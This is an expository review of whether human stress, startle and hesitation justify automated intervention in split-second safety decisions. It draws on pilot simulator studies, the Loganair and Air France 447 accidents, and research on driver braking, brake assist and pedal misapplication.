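# Human stress, panic and hesitation as reasons for automated intervention in time-critical safety decisions

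## The argument for letting a machine act, and the main objection

In an automated intervention, a machine adds to, replaces or blocks what the person in control is doing. Cars, airliners, fighter aircraft, nuclear plants and air-defence systems all have some form of it, and the case for it is easiest to make where an emergency lasts seconds. Suppose a driver comes over a rise at 70 km/h on a dry road and finds a van standing in the lane 50 metres ahead. If the driver brakes fully after one second, the car stops in about 43 metres. If the driver freezes for one second more, the car hits the van at roughly 50 km/h. If the driver reacts on time but brakes at half the force the car could use, it hits at a little over 40 km/h. If the driver presses the accelerator by mistake, it hits at more than 70 km/h. Many cars now have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car or adds to the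 driver's braking when its sensors and software indicate that a collision is imminent.

### Three kinds of failure

The driver in the example can fail by acting late or not at all, by acting too weakly, or by doing the wrong thing. Each failure needs a different remedy. A driver who never touches the brake needs the machine to brake for them, while one who brakes too gently needs it only to add force. A driver pressing the wrong pedal is the hard case, because the machine has to block or outweigh the driver's command without knowing whether the driver means it.

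The failure alone does not reveal its cause. Researchers distinguish several reactions that everyday speech often confuses. Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat that seems to exceed a person's ability to cope. Startle is an involuntary reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang. The person blinks and flinches within about a tenth of a second, and their heart then races if the threat persists. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happens, which forces them to reinterpret the situation. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish this distinction between startle and surprise in aviation research.

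Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, built simulator scenarios around the difference between startle and surprise. A lightning strike on a night when thunderstorms are forecast should startle a pilot without causing much surprise, while a main flight display that silently goes black should surprise the pilot without being startling. Heavy cargo that breaks loose with a crash and throws the nose up should do both. In their data, pilots who reported more startle also processed information more slowly, but surprise showed no such link. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, add that the absence of something expected can surprise people but not startle them. They also list freezing among the effects of both,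 so a driver who sits motionless behind the wheel may be startled or surprised. Strong or lasting forms of both can turn into acute stress.

Panic here means fear strong enough to disrupt control of one's actions. Engineers call hard emergency braking "panic braking", but the driver need not be panicking, and braking hard is often the right thing to do. Hesitation is the delay between noticing a danger and acting on it. Measuring the delay does not reveal its cause. The driver may be frightened or confused, or may be sensibly waiting to see whether a child on the kerb steps out.

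### Four premises

The argument for letting a machine act in such moments depends on four premises, any of which could be false in a given case.

1. People fail in emergencies, and stress is part of the reason.
2. The machine does not suffer from stress.
3. The machine reads the situation well enough: its sensors and software register what is there and what will happen next if nobody acts.
4. There is no time for a person to check the machine's reading before it acts.

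Harel makes nearly this argument in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, a paper on his personal website, and it should count only as his view. He holds that people are best at coping with the unexpected, but that they make mistakes under stress and may freeze when highly alarmed. He would therefore leave the person in charge by default and let automation override only when the predicted time to the accident has become too short. He calculates that time from a trend. If a system becomes dangerous at 80 °C, is now at 35 °C and warms by 2 °C a minute, the operators have 22.5 minutes, which is plenty. The same calculation for the car and the van gives a time to collision (the time until impact if neither changes speed or direction) of about 2.6 seconds. The five well-known sea and air accidents that Harel cites illustrate his position but don't test it, because investigators seldom write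 up emergencies that people handled successfully.

The argument depends less on the premise about stress than it seems to. AEB helps a driver who is looking at a phone as much as one who is rigid with fright, and stress is only one of many causes of human error. Others include inattention, fatigue, poor training, wrong information and bad design. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts how the psychologists Fitts and Jones studied American military pilots who had operated the wrong control, for instance by confusing the landing gear lever with the flap lever. Practically all pilots, whatever their experience, admitted to errors of this general sort. Fitts and Jones traced many of them to the cockpit's layout, and the remedy was to standardise and rearrange the controls.

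So the cause matters even when the failure looks the same. If stress made the pilot grab the wrong lever, practice or an automatic safeguard might help. If the pilot confused two levers because their knobs were identical, changing one knob is the cheaper fix. The share of accidents "due to human error" is therefore not enough to support the stress premise, because it doesn't separate errors caused by stress from errors with other causes.

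Wrong information is a special case because it can make the machine fail too. Harel describes the loss of an Aeroperú Boeing 757 in 1996, after a maintenance crew left adhesive tape over the ports through which the aircraft senses air pressure. The pilots received false speeds and altitudes and contradictory warnings, and all 70 people on board died. The pilots' stress must have been extreme, but removing it would not have corrected the data, and an automatic system that used the same ports would have received the same false numbers.

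Machines do not suffer from stress, but this is an advantage only while they are working and their inputs are sound. Ice, dirt, overload and software faults can stop a machine from working, sometimes just when the person is under most strain. On Air France 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then pulled the nose up into a stall.

### The objection

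The standard objection to this argument is that people can still understand situations that a machine misreads, and that when a machine misreads a situation, its response will be wrong even if it is fast and unaffected by stress.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that artificial intelligence systems in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure can cope with the kinds of variation found in the historical data they learn from. Faced with something new, they may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are still better at interpreting context and at reframing a problem that no longer fits the procedure. The paper is conceptual and draws on other people's research, so it explains why systems would misread new situations but does not measure how often they do.

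Sharma and Pursiainen also accept that stress, overload and bias degrade human decisions in a crisis, and they would leave some functions entirely to machines, such as balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow. This narrows the disagreement. Reframing a problem takes time, and a person's better understanding helps in an emergency only if the person can reach it and act on it before the harm occurs. The objection is therefore strong for a grid failure that unfolds over an hour, but much weaker for the van example, which allows only 2.6 seconds. Even with so little time, a driver who already knows that the "obstacle" is a drifting plastic sheet does not need any to reframe the problem.

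A machine that misreads a situation can make two kinds of error. A false activation is an intervention when no danger called for one. In cars, people often call this phantom braking, and part of the risk falls on whoever is driving behind. A missed activation is a failure to intervene when intervention was needed. The "well enough" in the premise applies to both kinds of error, and requires only that the machine's errors do less harm than the errors people would make in the same seconds.

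Two further terms apply when the person's commands conflict with the machine's. An override is an action by the person that cancels or outweighs the machine's intervention, such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard. Authority refers to whose command takes effect. A driver may have the authority to cancel a braking intervention but lack the time to use it.

### Fixed rules and learned perception

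How a machine misreads a situation depends on how it works. Many intervening systems follow fixed rules, comparing measured quantities with limits that engineers set in advance. The simplest kind is a hardware interlock that stops an operator from opening a valve out of sequence. Reactor protection systems shut a nuclear plant down when pressure, temperature or neutron flux crosses a set value. Flight-envelope protection on an airliner limits how close the pilot's commands can bring the aircraft to a stall. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on some fighter aircraft, Auto-GCAS, projects the flight path against a stored terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. Harel cites Auto-GCAS as a demonstration of what AI can do, but engineers wrote its rule rather than having the system learn it from examples.

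Developers use learned perception when no one can write rules describing what the danger looks like. An AEB system with a camera typically uses a model trained on large numbers of images to pick out cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The decision to brake may still follow a written rule, such as a threshold on time to collision, so one system can combine learned perception with fixed rules. A fixed-rule system goes wrong when a sensor gives a false value or when something happens that its designers did not plan for. A system with learned perception can go wrong in the same ways, and can also fail to recognise an object that looks unlike the training images. Sharma and Pursiainen's warning about novelty applies mainly to the learned part. The record of reactor trips is therefore weak evidence of how reliable camera-based braking is, and vice versa.

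### From Fitts's list to Bainbridge's ironies

Both sides of the dispute go back at least to 1951. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) advised an American government board on what people and machines should each do in future air-traffic control. Ten psychologists drew up the report, and one page of it became famous as "Fitts's list". The psychologists judged that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, performing routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many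 things at once.

An emergency that lasts seconds calls for abilities from both columns of the list, the machine's speed and the human's pattern recognition and judgement, so people can cite the list for or against automated intervention. The psychologists limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and added that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. That caution was wise, because only people could then tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and a camera with a trained model now does a version of that task.

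Fitts and colleagues gave a more balanced account of stress than the modern argument does. They called people "notoriously variable" under extreme stress, because some break down completely while others perform creditably. But complex machines could also break down under overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed in disasters in which informed people believed human operators would have got at least some calls through. The psychologists said their information on overload was very sketchy and asked for research. They were much firmer that machines should monitor people, because people make poor monitors, and they wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone to break a basic safety rule, such as the one against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This was a proposal for automated intervention by a fixed rule, made decades before cars had anything of the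 kind.

Later researchers objected to the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011) collect their objections in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, but defend the list as a sound first approximation. Its eleven statements don't account for stress or time pressure, although the surrounding text discusses overload. A deeper criticism, from Dekker and Woods, is that giving a task to a computer, as well as removing a human weakness, changes what the person does and so creates new, unplanned strengths and weaknesses.

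Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already worked out that criticism in detail for chemical plants and flight decks. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest, and must now do them with less practice. Manual skill fades without use. Operators also need time to build up a sense of what the plant is doing, and those about to take over manual control would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get it. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Nor can anyone verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it decides faster and weighs more factors than its supervisor can. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task, and her argument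 is the strongest early support for the premise that a person has no time to check. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her theme to training and procedures, and treats the variability of human performance as an asset on which those measures depend.

People often cite Bainbridge as a critic of automation, and she is one where failures develop slowly. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also advised that machine checks on human error should apply to the effect of an action, except where a task requires a fixed sequence of steps. Checking the steps means assuming that the designer knows how the operator intends to reach the goal.

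## Finding out how stress affects trained people, and whether training is enough

Airline pilots are a demanding test of the idea that stress makes people fail in emergencies, because airlines select them partly for their resistance to stress, train them for emergencies throughout their careers and check them regularly in simulators. If stress still impairs them, it probably impairs people with less practice too, and training is unlikely to solve the problem for drivers, who get much less of it. Pilots are also convenient to study, because researchers can put working pilots in a moving simulator, set off a bang and record every movement of the controls.

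### From the bang to a new understanding

When a pilot hears a loud bang shortly after take-off and the aircraft starts to roll, the startle reflex comes first. According to *Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European aviation safety agency EASA, a mild reflex lasts less than a second and a strong one about a second and a half.

The brain processes the bang along two routes at once. On the faster route, a crude signal passes through the thalamus, a relay for the senses, to the amygdala, which triggers the bodily alarm: a racing heart, tense muscles, adrenaline. The slower route runs through the cortex, where a fuller analysis may show that there is no danger, but by then the alarm has already started. It fades if the pilot soon learns that all is well, but it can persist while the situation stays unclear. The same signal affects people differently.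 Someone who is tired or already tense, or who has bad memories of a stall exercise, may react much more strongly to a stall warning than a colleague who found the exercise easy.

If the alarm persists, acute stress begins to narrow the pilot's attention to whatever is most conspicuous, which is not always what matters most, and the pilot searches less for other signals. Working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment, also becomes less reliable. A stressed pilot may stare at a flashing caption while the airspeed falls, or forget a heading that the controller gave ten seconds earlier.

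Surprise makes a different demand, which a 2017 model by Landman, Groen and colleagues describes in terms of frames. A frame is a person's current explanation of what is happening, and it guides what they expect, where they look and what they do. As long as events fit the frame, the pilot perceives, judges and acts with little effort. When events depart from it enough to matter, the pilot has to switch to slower, deliberate thinking, called reframing. The pilot tries another explanation, checks it against the instruments, and drops it if it fails. *Quantifying Startle and Surprise* (Chen, 2025) sets out the model and applies it to real flights.

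Reframing depends on deliberate attention and working memory, and stress weakens both. The longer the pilot goes without an explanation that works, the longer the threat lasts and the more stress builds up. Landman (2019) notes that a surprise people cannot resolve can end in confusion, loss of overview and panic.

The same sequence can lead to freezing or to hasty action. Startle first interrupts movement, so people stop what they were doing. A pilot may also sit still later because they have no explanation that would suggest what to do. Hasty action comes from holding on to the first explanation, or from acting without one. NLR warns that pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. A strong alarm creates a sense of urgency that leads people to skip slow analysis, which sometimes happens only hours after the event.

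### How large the impairment is and how long it lasts

The mechanism is plausible, but the effect may be too small to matter. Chen and colleagues tried to measure it in 26 professional pilots, who each flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. While flying, the pilots heard a spoken digit every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared each pilot's response times in the 28 seconds after each event with that pilot's times on the runway. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from one to five.

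Startle was associated with only a small slowing, of 49 milliseconds for each additional point on the scale, or about 0.2 seconds from bottom to top. Neither startle nor surprise measurably affected how many digits the pilots classified correctly.

The nature of the emergency mattered more. An engine failure, which forced pilots to hold the aircraft straight by hand, cut accuracy by about 25 percentage points and slowed responses by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise in the response times. The lightning strike was the most startling of the eight events, but it required pilots only to keep flying, and they responded about as fast after it as they did during a normal take-off.

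This experiment does not justify adding 0.2 seconds to anyone's reaction time. The researchers had told the pilots to put flying first, so slower clicks mean that the pilots had less attention to spare, not that they flew worse. The pilots also gave their ratings after the flight, and those who had struggled may have remembered the event as more startling than it was. But they all knew they were in no physical danger in the simulator, so startle is probably stronger in a real emergency.

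The lack of a link between surprise and slower responses needs similar caution. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have been puzzling enough to require much reframing. Responses did tend to be slower in the more surprising scenarios, but there were only eight scenarios, and the surprising ones also tended to be startling.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether startle itself impairs performance. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 laboratory study by Schwartz, Deniel and Causse in which startle did not impair participants and even slightly improved their performance when the mental task was hard. Those participants had only one task and faced no apparent threat, so they may have been able to compensate. In a simulated flight task that Duchevet and colleagues reported the same year, startle briefly disrupted performance and surprise had no distinct effect, which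 is closer to what Chen and colleagues found. Together, the experiments suggest that startle impairs people most when they are already busy.

Estimates of how long the impairment lasts depend on the task. NLR's research review gives a tenth of a second to three seconds for simple tasks, and up to ten seconds for more complex movements. Chen gives five to ten seconds for a skilled movement to return to normal, and adds that there is little evidence about thinking. In the simulator experiment, pilots responded most slowly to the first digit after the event. They soon recovered after the lightning strike and after a failure that turned the main flight display black. When they had to fly by hand against a fault, or when a false stall alarm kept sounding, they were still slower than normal at the end of the 28 seconds.

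None of these figures establishes the common claim that startle impairs a person for up to 30 seconds. The figures for movement are much shorter, and Chen and colleagues stopped measuring just before the 30-second mark, when some pilots were still struggling to control a damaged aircraft. Their slowness at that point may have come from workload rather than startle. The 30-second figure does not belong in a calculation of how much time a person has unless whoever uses it can name the experiment behind it and the task that was measured.

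Experience seems to help. In the simulator experiment, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less (a correlation of about −0.6), but they were also older, so the effect of experience cannot be separated from that of age. But when Chen pooled the data of 89 airline pilots from four earlier studies, flight hours made no significant difference to how startled, surprised or stressed the pilots said they were, although those with a more anxious disposition reported more stress. Perhaps experienced pilots feel the same alarm but need less attention to fly the aircraft, so they have more to spare.

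Accident statistics are a poor way to measure the size of the effect. NLR describes a study of 638 incident and accident reports in which Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch judged whether an unexpected event had made matters worse. It had in 72 per cent of the accidents, but also in 71 per cent of the reported flights that ended normally, so surprise alone hardly distinguishes the two groups. Surprises are also common. In a survey that Chen cites, 200 airline pilots reported that the automation did something unexpected about three times a year on average. Of 180 such cases, 90 per cent never put the aircraft into an undesired state and one per cent led to damage.

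### Stress or confusing information?

The crash of Air France 447 is probably the best-known example of trained people failing under stress. Ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors for only about a minute, but the autopilot, which followed fixed rules, disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The pilots then pulled the plane into a stall, and it hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

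One explanation is that stress overwhelmed the crew. NLR suggests that the pilots stayed alarmed because the situation remained unclear, that one of them may have been pulling back without knowing it, and that they had too little mental capacity left to realise that the aircraft had stalled. NLR presents this as an assumption, and it would be hard to confirm because nobody measured the pilots' stress.

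Another possible explanation is that the instruments and warnings misled the pilots. The speed readings were false at first. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could raise the speed enough to restart the warning, while raising the nose could stop it again. Even a calm pilot might have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

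A simulator experiment suggests how false speed readings can affect pilots who are in no real danger. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020), 24 airline pilots took off in a simulated light aircraft whose speed reading drifted away from the true speed by one knot every second. After two minutes, half of them still had the engines at full power, although a checklist in the cockpit listed the correct power settings. This result makes it hard to blame the delay on Air France 447 on stress alone, although that crew was flying an airliner over the ocean at night, not a light aircraft near an airfield.

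The crew of Loganair flight 6780 survived, so Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch could compare what the pilots remembered with what the recorders had stored (*Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO*, 2016). On 15 December 2014, the aircraft was carrying 33 people to Sumburgh in Shetland, and the crew had just broken off the approach because of a storm cloud. The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet when lightning struck the aircraft. The commander stopped in the middle of a radio call and began pulling the nose up.

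The autopilot was still on, following a fixed rule to return to the selected altitude, so it trimmed the nose further down as the aircraft climbed. On most airliners, pulling hard on the controls or pressing the trim switches would have disconnected it, but neither did so on the Saab 2000. The controls felt unusually heavy, and the commander seems to have concluded that the lightning had damaged them. At 4,000 feet he could no longer counter the trim, even with the control column fully back. The nose dropped to 19 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft descended at up to 9,500 feet a minute. Early in the descent, a brief, unrelated data fault happened to disconnect the autopilot. The pilots' commands then took effect, and the aircraft began to climb again from 1,100 feet above the sea.

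There is good evidence of stress here. Captions on the displays and repeated chimes warned that the autopilot was trimming against the pilots, but the commander did not recall noticing the chimes or the central warning display. Both pilots later remembered hearing the autopilot disconnect when the lightning struck, although it had stayed on. The AAIB points to an experiment by Dehais and colleagues with 28 pilots in a simulator. Of those who faced windshear, a sudden change of wind, 57 per cent failed to hear a landing-gear alarm, while all the others heard it. The experiment was designed to raise the pilots' workload, not to frighten them, so people can miss an alarm simply because they are busy.

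Equally good evidence shows that the pilots had confusing information. The letters "AP" stayed on the main display whether the autopilot was on or off, and only their colour changed. The lever that showed the autopilot's status was outside the pilots' forward view. The commander also had a reason to believe that the autopilot was off. He had 4,640 hours on an older type, the Saab 340, but only 143 on the Saab 2000. Chen explains that in training on the older type, he had practised a lightning strike that knocked out the generators and with them the autopilot. He had also briefed his co-pilot on a possible strike a few minutes before it happened. This preparation should have protected him from surprise, but it may have led him to misinterpret what was happening.

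If the commander had frozen, the autopilot would probably have held 2,000 feet and the passengers would have noticed little more than a flash and a bang, so hesitating can be safer than acting. Changing the autopilot would have been a surer remedy than removing the pilots' stress. The AAIB calculated that an autopilot designed to disconnect when a pilot pulled firmly on the controls would have done so about 20 seconds after the strike, at 2,200 feet, before the aircraft entered the dive. Of the 22 airliner types it surveyed, only the Saab 2000 had no such feature. Regulators had already forced changes to the Airbus A300 and the Fokker 100 after similar events, including a fatal crash at Nagoya in 1994.

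The AAIB therefore aimed its recommendations at autopilot design and certification. It also questioned how much simulator training can change pilots' instinctive reactions under such stress.

### Training people to recover

Others are more hopeful because, if stress makes reframing difficult, pilots might learn a short routine that calms them down and then makes them look at the whole situation. The pilot would still make the decision. Landman and colleagues tested such a routine in 2020 with the same 24 pilots who faced the drifting airspeed.

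Twelve of the pilots learned a routine with the mnemonic COOL: calm down (take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands), observe (call out basic readings such as pitch, speed and altitude), outline the problem, and lead (choose a plan and follow it through). The other twelve practised on the same failures without the routine. All 24 then flew four test scenarios: the drifting airspeed, a wing flap that stayed up when the other extended, heavy cargo that slid to the tail, and a false stall warning after a bird strike.

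The researchers scored each pilot against a list of criteria. The pilots with the routine made better decisions, meeting 60 per cent of the decision criteria on average, against 34 per cent in the other group. For instance, they more often left the flaps alone after the fault had appeared, or allowed themselves a longer final approach when the speed was unreliable. But they were worse at the immediate handling of the aircraft, where they met 55 per cent of the criteria against 78 per cent. When the flap failed, all twelve pilots without the routine stopped the roll before it reached 40 degrees, compared with eight of the twelve with the routine.

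The cargo shift suggests one reason, because it threw the nose up violently and the pilot had to push it down at once. Landman and colleagues had voice recordings of eight pilots who knew the routine and let the nose rise too far. Five of them started calling out instrument readings before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and reported the pitch, the bank and a stall warning while the aircraft was still stalling. The researchers had told everyone that flying the aircraft came first. They think the pilots may have been too eager to try what they had just learned, which is possible because the test came right after the training. More practice might cure that, but the benefit might also weaken as skills fade between training and a real emergency.

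The routine made the pilots more cautious, but it did not help them understand what was wrong. Both groups met half of the criteria for diagnosis, and none of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved. The pilots with the routine still chose safer options, such as setting the flaps early, at a safe height, in case the nose rose again. Acting safely without knowing the cause is a useful human ability in an unfamiliar emergency, but it differs from the superior understanding that people usually cite when arguing against automation. The pilots with the routine also reported somewhat more anxiety on average, though with groups this small the difference could be chance.

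NLR had tried a similar technique in 2016 with forty volunteer pilots from the Dutch airline KLM. After a classroom session and a simulator session, the pilots were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching alone worked less well, and NLR concluded that pilots would need to repeat the training for its effects to last. Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots were asked to carry out the technique properly, not to make the best decision, so the trial could not show whether the technique leads to better outcomes.

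Evidence from everyday flying is even scarcer, because researchers cannot schedule real emergencies. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 airline pilots who use the "Reset Method" routine in service. The pilots generally felt that it prepared them mentally and reduced their stress. However, they used some steps more than others, and some pilots found the routine hard to fit into the procedures for a sudden loss of control or an emergency landing. One reason they gave for leaving it out was the urge to act quickly.

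Such techniques are hardest to use in the situations where they would help most, which the researchers call the startle paradox. Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues, in *First Look*, give the example of a flight-deck window that cracks in flight. A survey cannot establish whether pilots who used the method flew better, and pilots who like a method may overstate its benefits. But they had no obvious reason to invent the difficulty of using it under pressure, and the difficulty they reported matches what happened in the simulator when the cargo shifted. In 2024, EASA still judged that "not enough is known about how to mitigate" startle and surprise, as quoted in Vlaskamp's (2025) paper on helicopter pilots.

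### How much time training needs

Training in how to think helps when people have minutes to respond. A pilot who has the aircraft under control and several minutes before landing can take a breath, read the instruments and choose a cautious plan, and the COOL experiment suggests that practice improves the plan. In such emergencies, better training is a real alternative to automated intervention. It is also the safer choice if the machine's designers never considered the problem.

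Over the first ten seconds or so, a thinking routine is more likely to get in the way than to help. A practised action that needs no diagnosis can help, such as lowering the nose when a stall warning sounds. In the scenario with the false warning, 21 of the 24 pilots did this promptly. It was the right first response and did no harm at that height, but the danger they were responding to did not exist. A drilled action, much like a fixed rule in a machine, is quick because it skips interpretation, and it will be wrong whenever the signal is wrong. The Loganair commander's immediate pull on the controls was quick for the same reason. Trainers can reduce the risk by varying the exercises, so that pilots do not learn to expect a particular failure after a particular signal, but they cannot rehearse everything, since almost any event can surprise a crew.

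Training can help very little when a person has less than about three seconds to respond. After a startle, performance on even a simple task can take that long to recover, although it often recovers much faster. A driver who is 2.6 seconds from a stationary van has time for one movement at most. Practice could make the right movement more likely, but drivers, unlike airline pilots, do not return to a simulator every few months to rehearse it.

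## Finding out what drivers do in the last seconds before a crash

Drivers are harder to study than pilots in a simulator, because most crashes leave only damage, skid marks and the account of someone who may be shaken or worried about blame. Researchers disagree on how often drivers try to avoid the crash. Kaplan and Prato (2012) found an evasive action in 32 per cent of the crashes they analysed. Riexinger, Sherony and Gabler (2019), who studied collisions in which a car had crossed the centre line, found one in every case. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) compare the two results in *Looking for an out* and attribute the difference mainly to data quality.

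Recordings from cars fitted with cameras and sensors support the higher figure. Markkula and colleagues (2016) found that in rear-end crashes and near-crashes, the great majority of drivers did something to avoid the collision, and that they braked harder in more urgent situations. Drivers who do nothing therefore seem to be rare, at least when the danger is a car ahead.

### Late action, and the choice between braking and steering

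A driver's reaction time depends heavily on how the danger develops, though people often speak of it as fixed. In a simulator experiment by Lechner and Malaterre (1991), a car pulled out at a junction when the driver was 2.0 to 2.8 seconds away, and stopped in the way. Drivers lifted off the accelerator or began to steer after about 0.8 seconds, and braked after about one second. Although these reactions were not slow, 80 per cent of the drivers crashed.

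In a simulator study by Johnson and colleagues, drivers took 3.5 to 4 seconds to brake or steer. The other car drifted towards them gradually, so they needed longer to see that they would have to act. They had not frozen, although comparing their times with the usual one second would make it look as if they had.

Johnson and Engström work at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and has a commercial interest in how people compare with its software. Srinivasan, Özturk and Markkula are at the University of Leeds. The researchers asked 64 British drivers to follow a suburban road at 40 mph (about 64 km/h). After about 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car left its lane 5.15 seconds before it would have hit them. Each driver faced this only once, so nobody could learn to expect it.

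The oncoming car took one of three paths. On the steep path, it kept crossing towards the far kerb, which opened a gap near the centre of the road, and 19 of 21 drivers steered through it. On the shallow path, it stayed close to the centre line, leaving room beside the kerb, and 20 of 21 drivers got past. On the middle path, it came straight at the driver in the middle of the lane, and 19 of 22 drivers crashed.

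All three groups had the same 5.15 seconds, so lack of time does not explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues think the drivers on the middle path could not tell where the other car would go next. To test this, the researchers calculated every place the driver's car could reach within four seconds and removed those the oncoming car might also reach, given plausible limits on how hard each could brake and turn. The safe area that was left disappeared and then came back on the steep and shallow paths, but it never came back on the middle path. Many drivers on the middle path steered towards the kerb, changed their minds and steered the other way.

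Three drivers on the middle path escaped by steering towards the centre without braking, and two of them then ran partly off the road. With hindsight, that was the right manoeuvre, but if the oncoming driver had swerved back into his own lane, it would have caused a head-on collision, and several of the drivers who crashed would have escaped. Earlier researchers had called it irrational to steer in the direction the other car was already moving. Johnson and colleagues reply that those researchers judged drivers by an outcome the drivers could not have known.

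A machine would have faced the same uncertainty. It could have braked sooner and reduced the speed of impact for the 19 who crashed, but hard braking might also have prevented the only escape that worked. A test of whether a machine would have done better therefore has to cover several things the other driver might have done next, including things that driver did not do.

The simulator showed the road on a monitor and did not move, and the drivers were in no danger. Johnson and colleagues did not measure stress, so they cannot rule it out as a cause of the indecision. But a car suddenly heading towards the driver should be about as alarming on any of the three paths, and nearly everyone escaped on two of them.

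### Too little force on the brake

Since 1996, carmakers have offered brake assist to compensate for weak braking. The original system uses a fixed rule to identify an emergency. If the driver presses the pedal far enough, fast enough and hard enough, it adds braking force, up to the most the car can achieve. It has no camera or radar, so it cannot detect whether anything is in the way.

Popular accounts trace brake assist to tests in a Mercedes-Benz driving simulator in the early 1990s, in which more than 90 per cent of drivers supposedly braked too gently in an emergency. That figure is unverified, and it would be hard to use without knowing how many drivers took part, what they faced and how hard the testers thought they should brake. In *Human Performance Evaluation of Light Vehicle Brake Assist Systems*, Fitch, Blanco and colleagues (2010) say only that "many drivers" do not use the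 car's full braking power, and cite a 2007 paper by Breuer and others.

Fitch and colleagues tested brake assist for the American road-safety agency NHTSA on a 2006 Mercedes-Benz R350 and a 2007 Volvo S80, first using a mechanical device to press the pedal. When the device pressed the Mercedes's pedal just hard enough to trigger brake assist, the car stopped in about 6 metres less than with the system off. When the device pressed as hard as it could, brake assist shortened the stop by only about 3 centimetres, because there was almost no braking power left to add. The device could not trigger the Volvo's system at all. An expert test driver could, but whether it worked depended on tiny differences in how he pressed the pedal.

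They then recruited 64 drivers, balanced for age and sex, and gave each of them more than 20 minutes on a closed track to get used to one of the cars. At 45 mph (72 km/h), each driver unexpectedly met an inflatable barricade across the whole road. Eleven drivers stopped for it, and none of the 64 triggered brake assist.

The drivers who agreed to continue then approached the barricade again, knowing it was there. Three of them triggered brake assist, all older men in the Volvo. Finally, an experimenter showed the drivers how to make a hard emergency stop and had them practise it several times in response to an alarm. Even during this practice, only 18 of the 64, or 28 per cent, triggered brake assist.

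Stress cannot be the main reason for that last result. By then the drivers knew what was coming, had seen how to do it and faced no danger, yet 46 did not press the pedal as the system required. Fitch and colleagues describe weak braking as a physical limitation. Thirteen of the 18 who succeeded were in the younger group, which fits that explanation, although a difference of this size could be due to chance. Habit probably matters too, since many people have never braked as hard as their car allows.

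The drivers who did trigger brake assist stopped on average only 0.4 metres shorter than when the researchers had switched the system off, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, though two drivers gained more than 3 metres. The tests with the mechanical device suggest that the average gain was small because the system helps a lot only when a driver presses the pedal just hard enough to trigger it. A driver who presses slightly less hard gets no help, and one who stamps on the pedal hardly needs it.

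These results come from two old car models and an obstacle that some drivers may have recognised as harmless, so they do not give a general success rate for brake assist. But they show that a system designed around a fast, forceful stamp on the pedal will miss real emergencies in which the driver brakes late or tentatively. Fitch and colleagues thought that systems that monitor the road would help more, because they do not depend on how the driver presses the pedal.

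### The wrong pedal

Researchers call it pedal misapplication when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. For decades they counted such crashes by searching police and investigators' reports for phrases such as "hit the gas instead". *Pedal Misapplication* (Smith, 2022) used the same method, with more than 3,000 confirmed cases from North Carolina and 33 from a national survey, and estimated that these crashes make up about 0.2 per cent of the total. That figure is almost certainly too low, because drivers may not realise or admit what they did, and those who die or are seriously injured cannot explain it.

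Event data recorders avoid that problem because they store a car's speed and pedal positions from the seconds before a crash. Smith, Sherony and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, searched American recorder data for crashes in which the driver had pressed the accelerator sharply. They excluded crashes at junctions and those that began from a standstill, where a sharp press is often deliberate. After weighting the sample to represent the whole country, they found evidence of pedal misapplication in 4.6 per cent of crashes. In more than half of these cases, the driver pressed the pedal less than two seconds before the collision. Over a quarter of the drivers pushed it to the floor. *Methodology for the Identification of Pedal Misapplication using Event Data Recorders* (Smith, Sherony and Gabler, 2021) gives the same percentage, but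 it is an earlier account of the same analysis, not independent confirmation.

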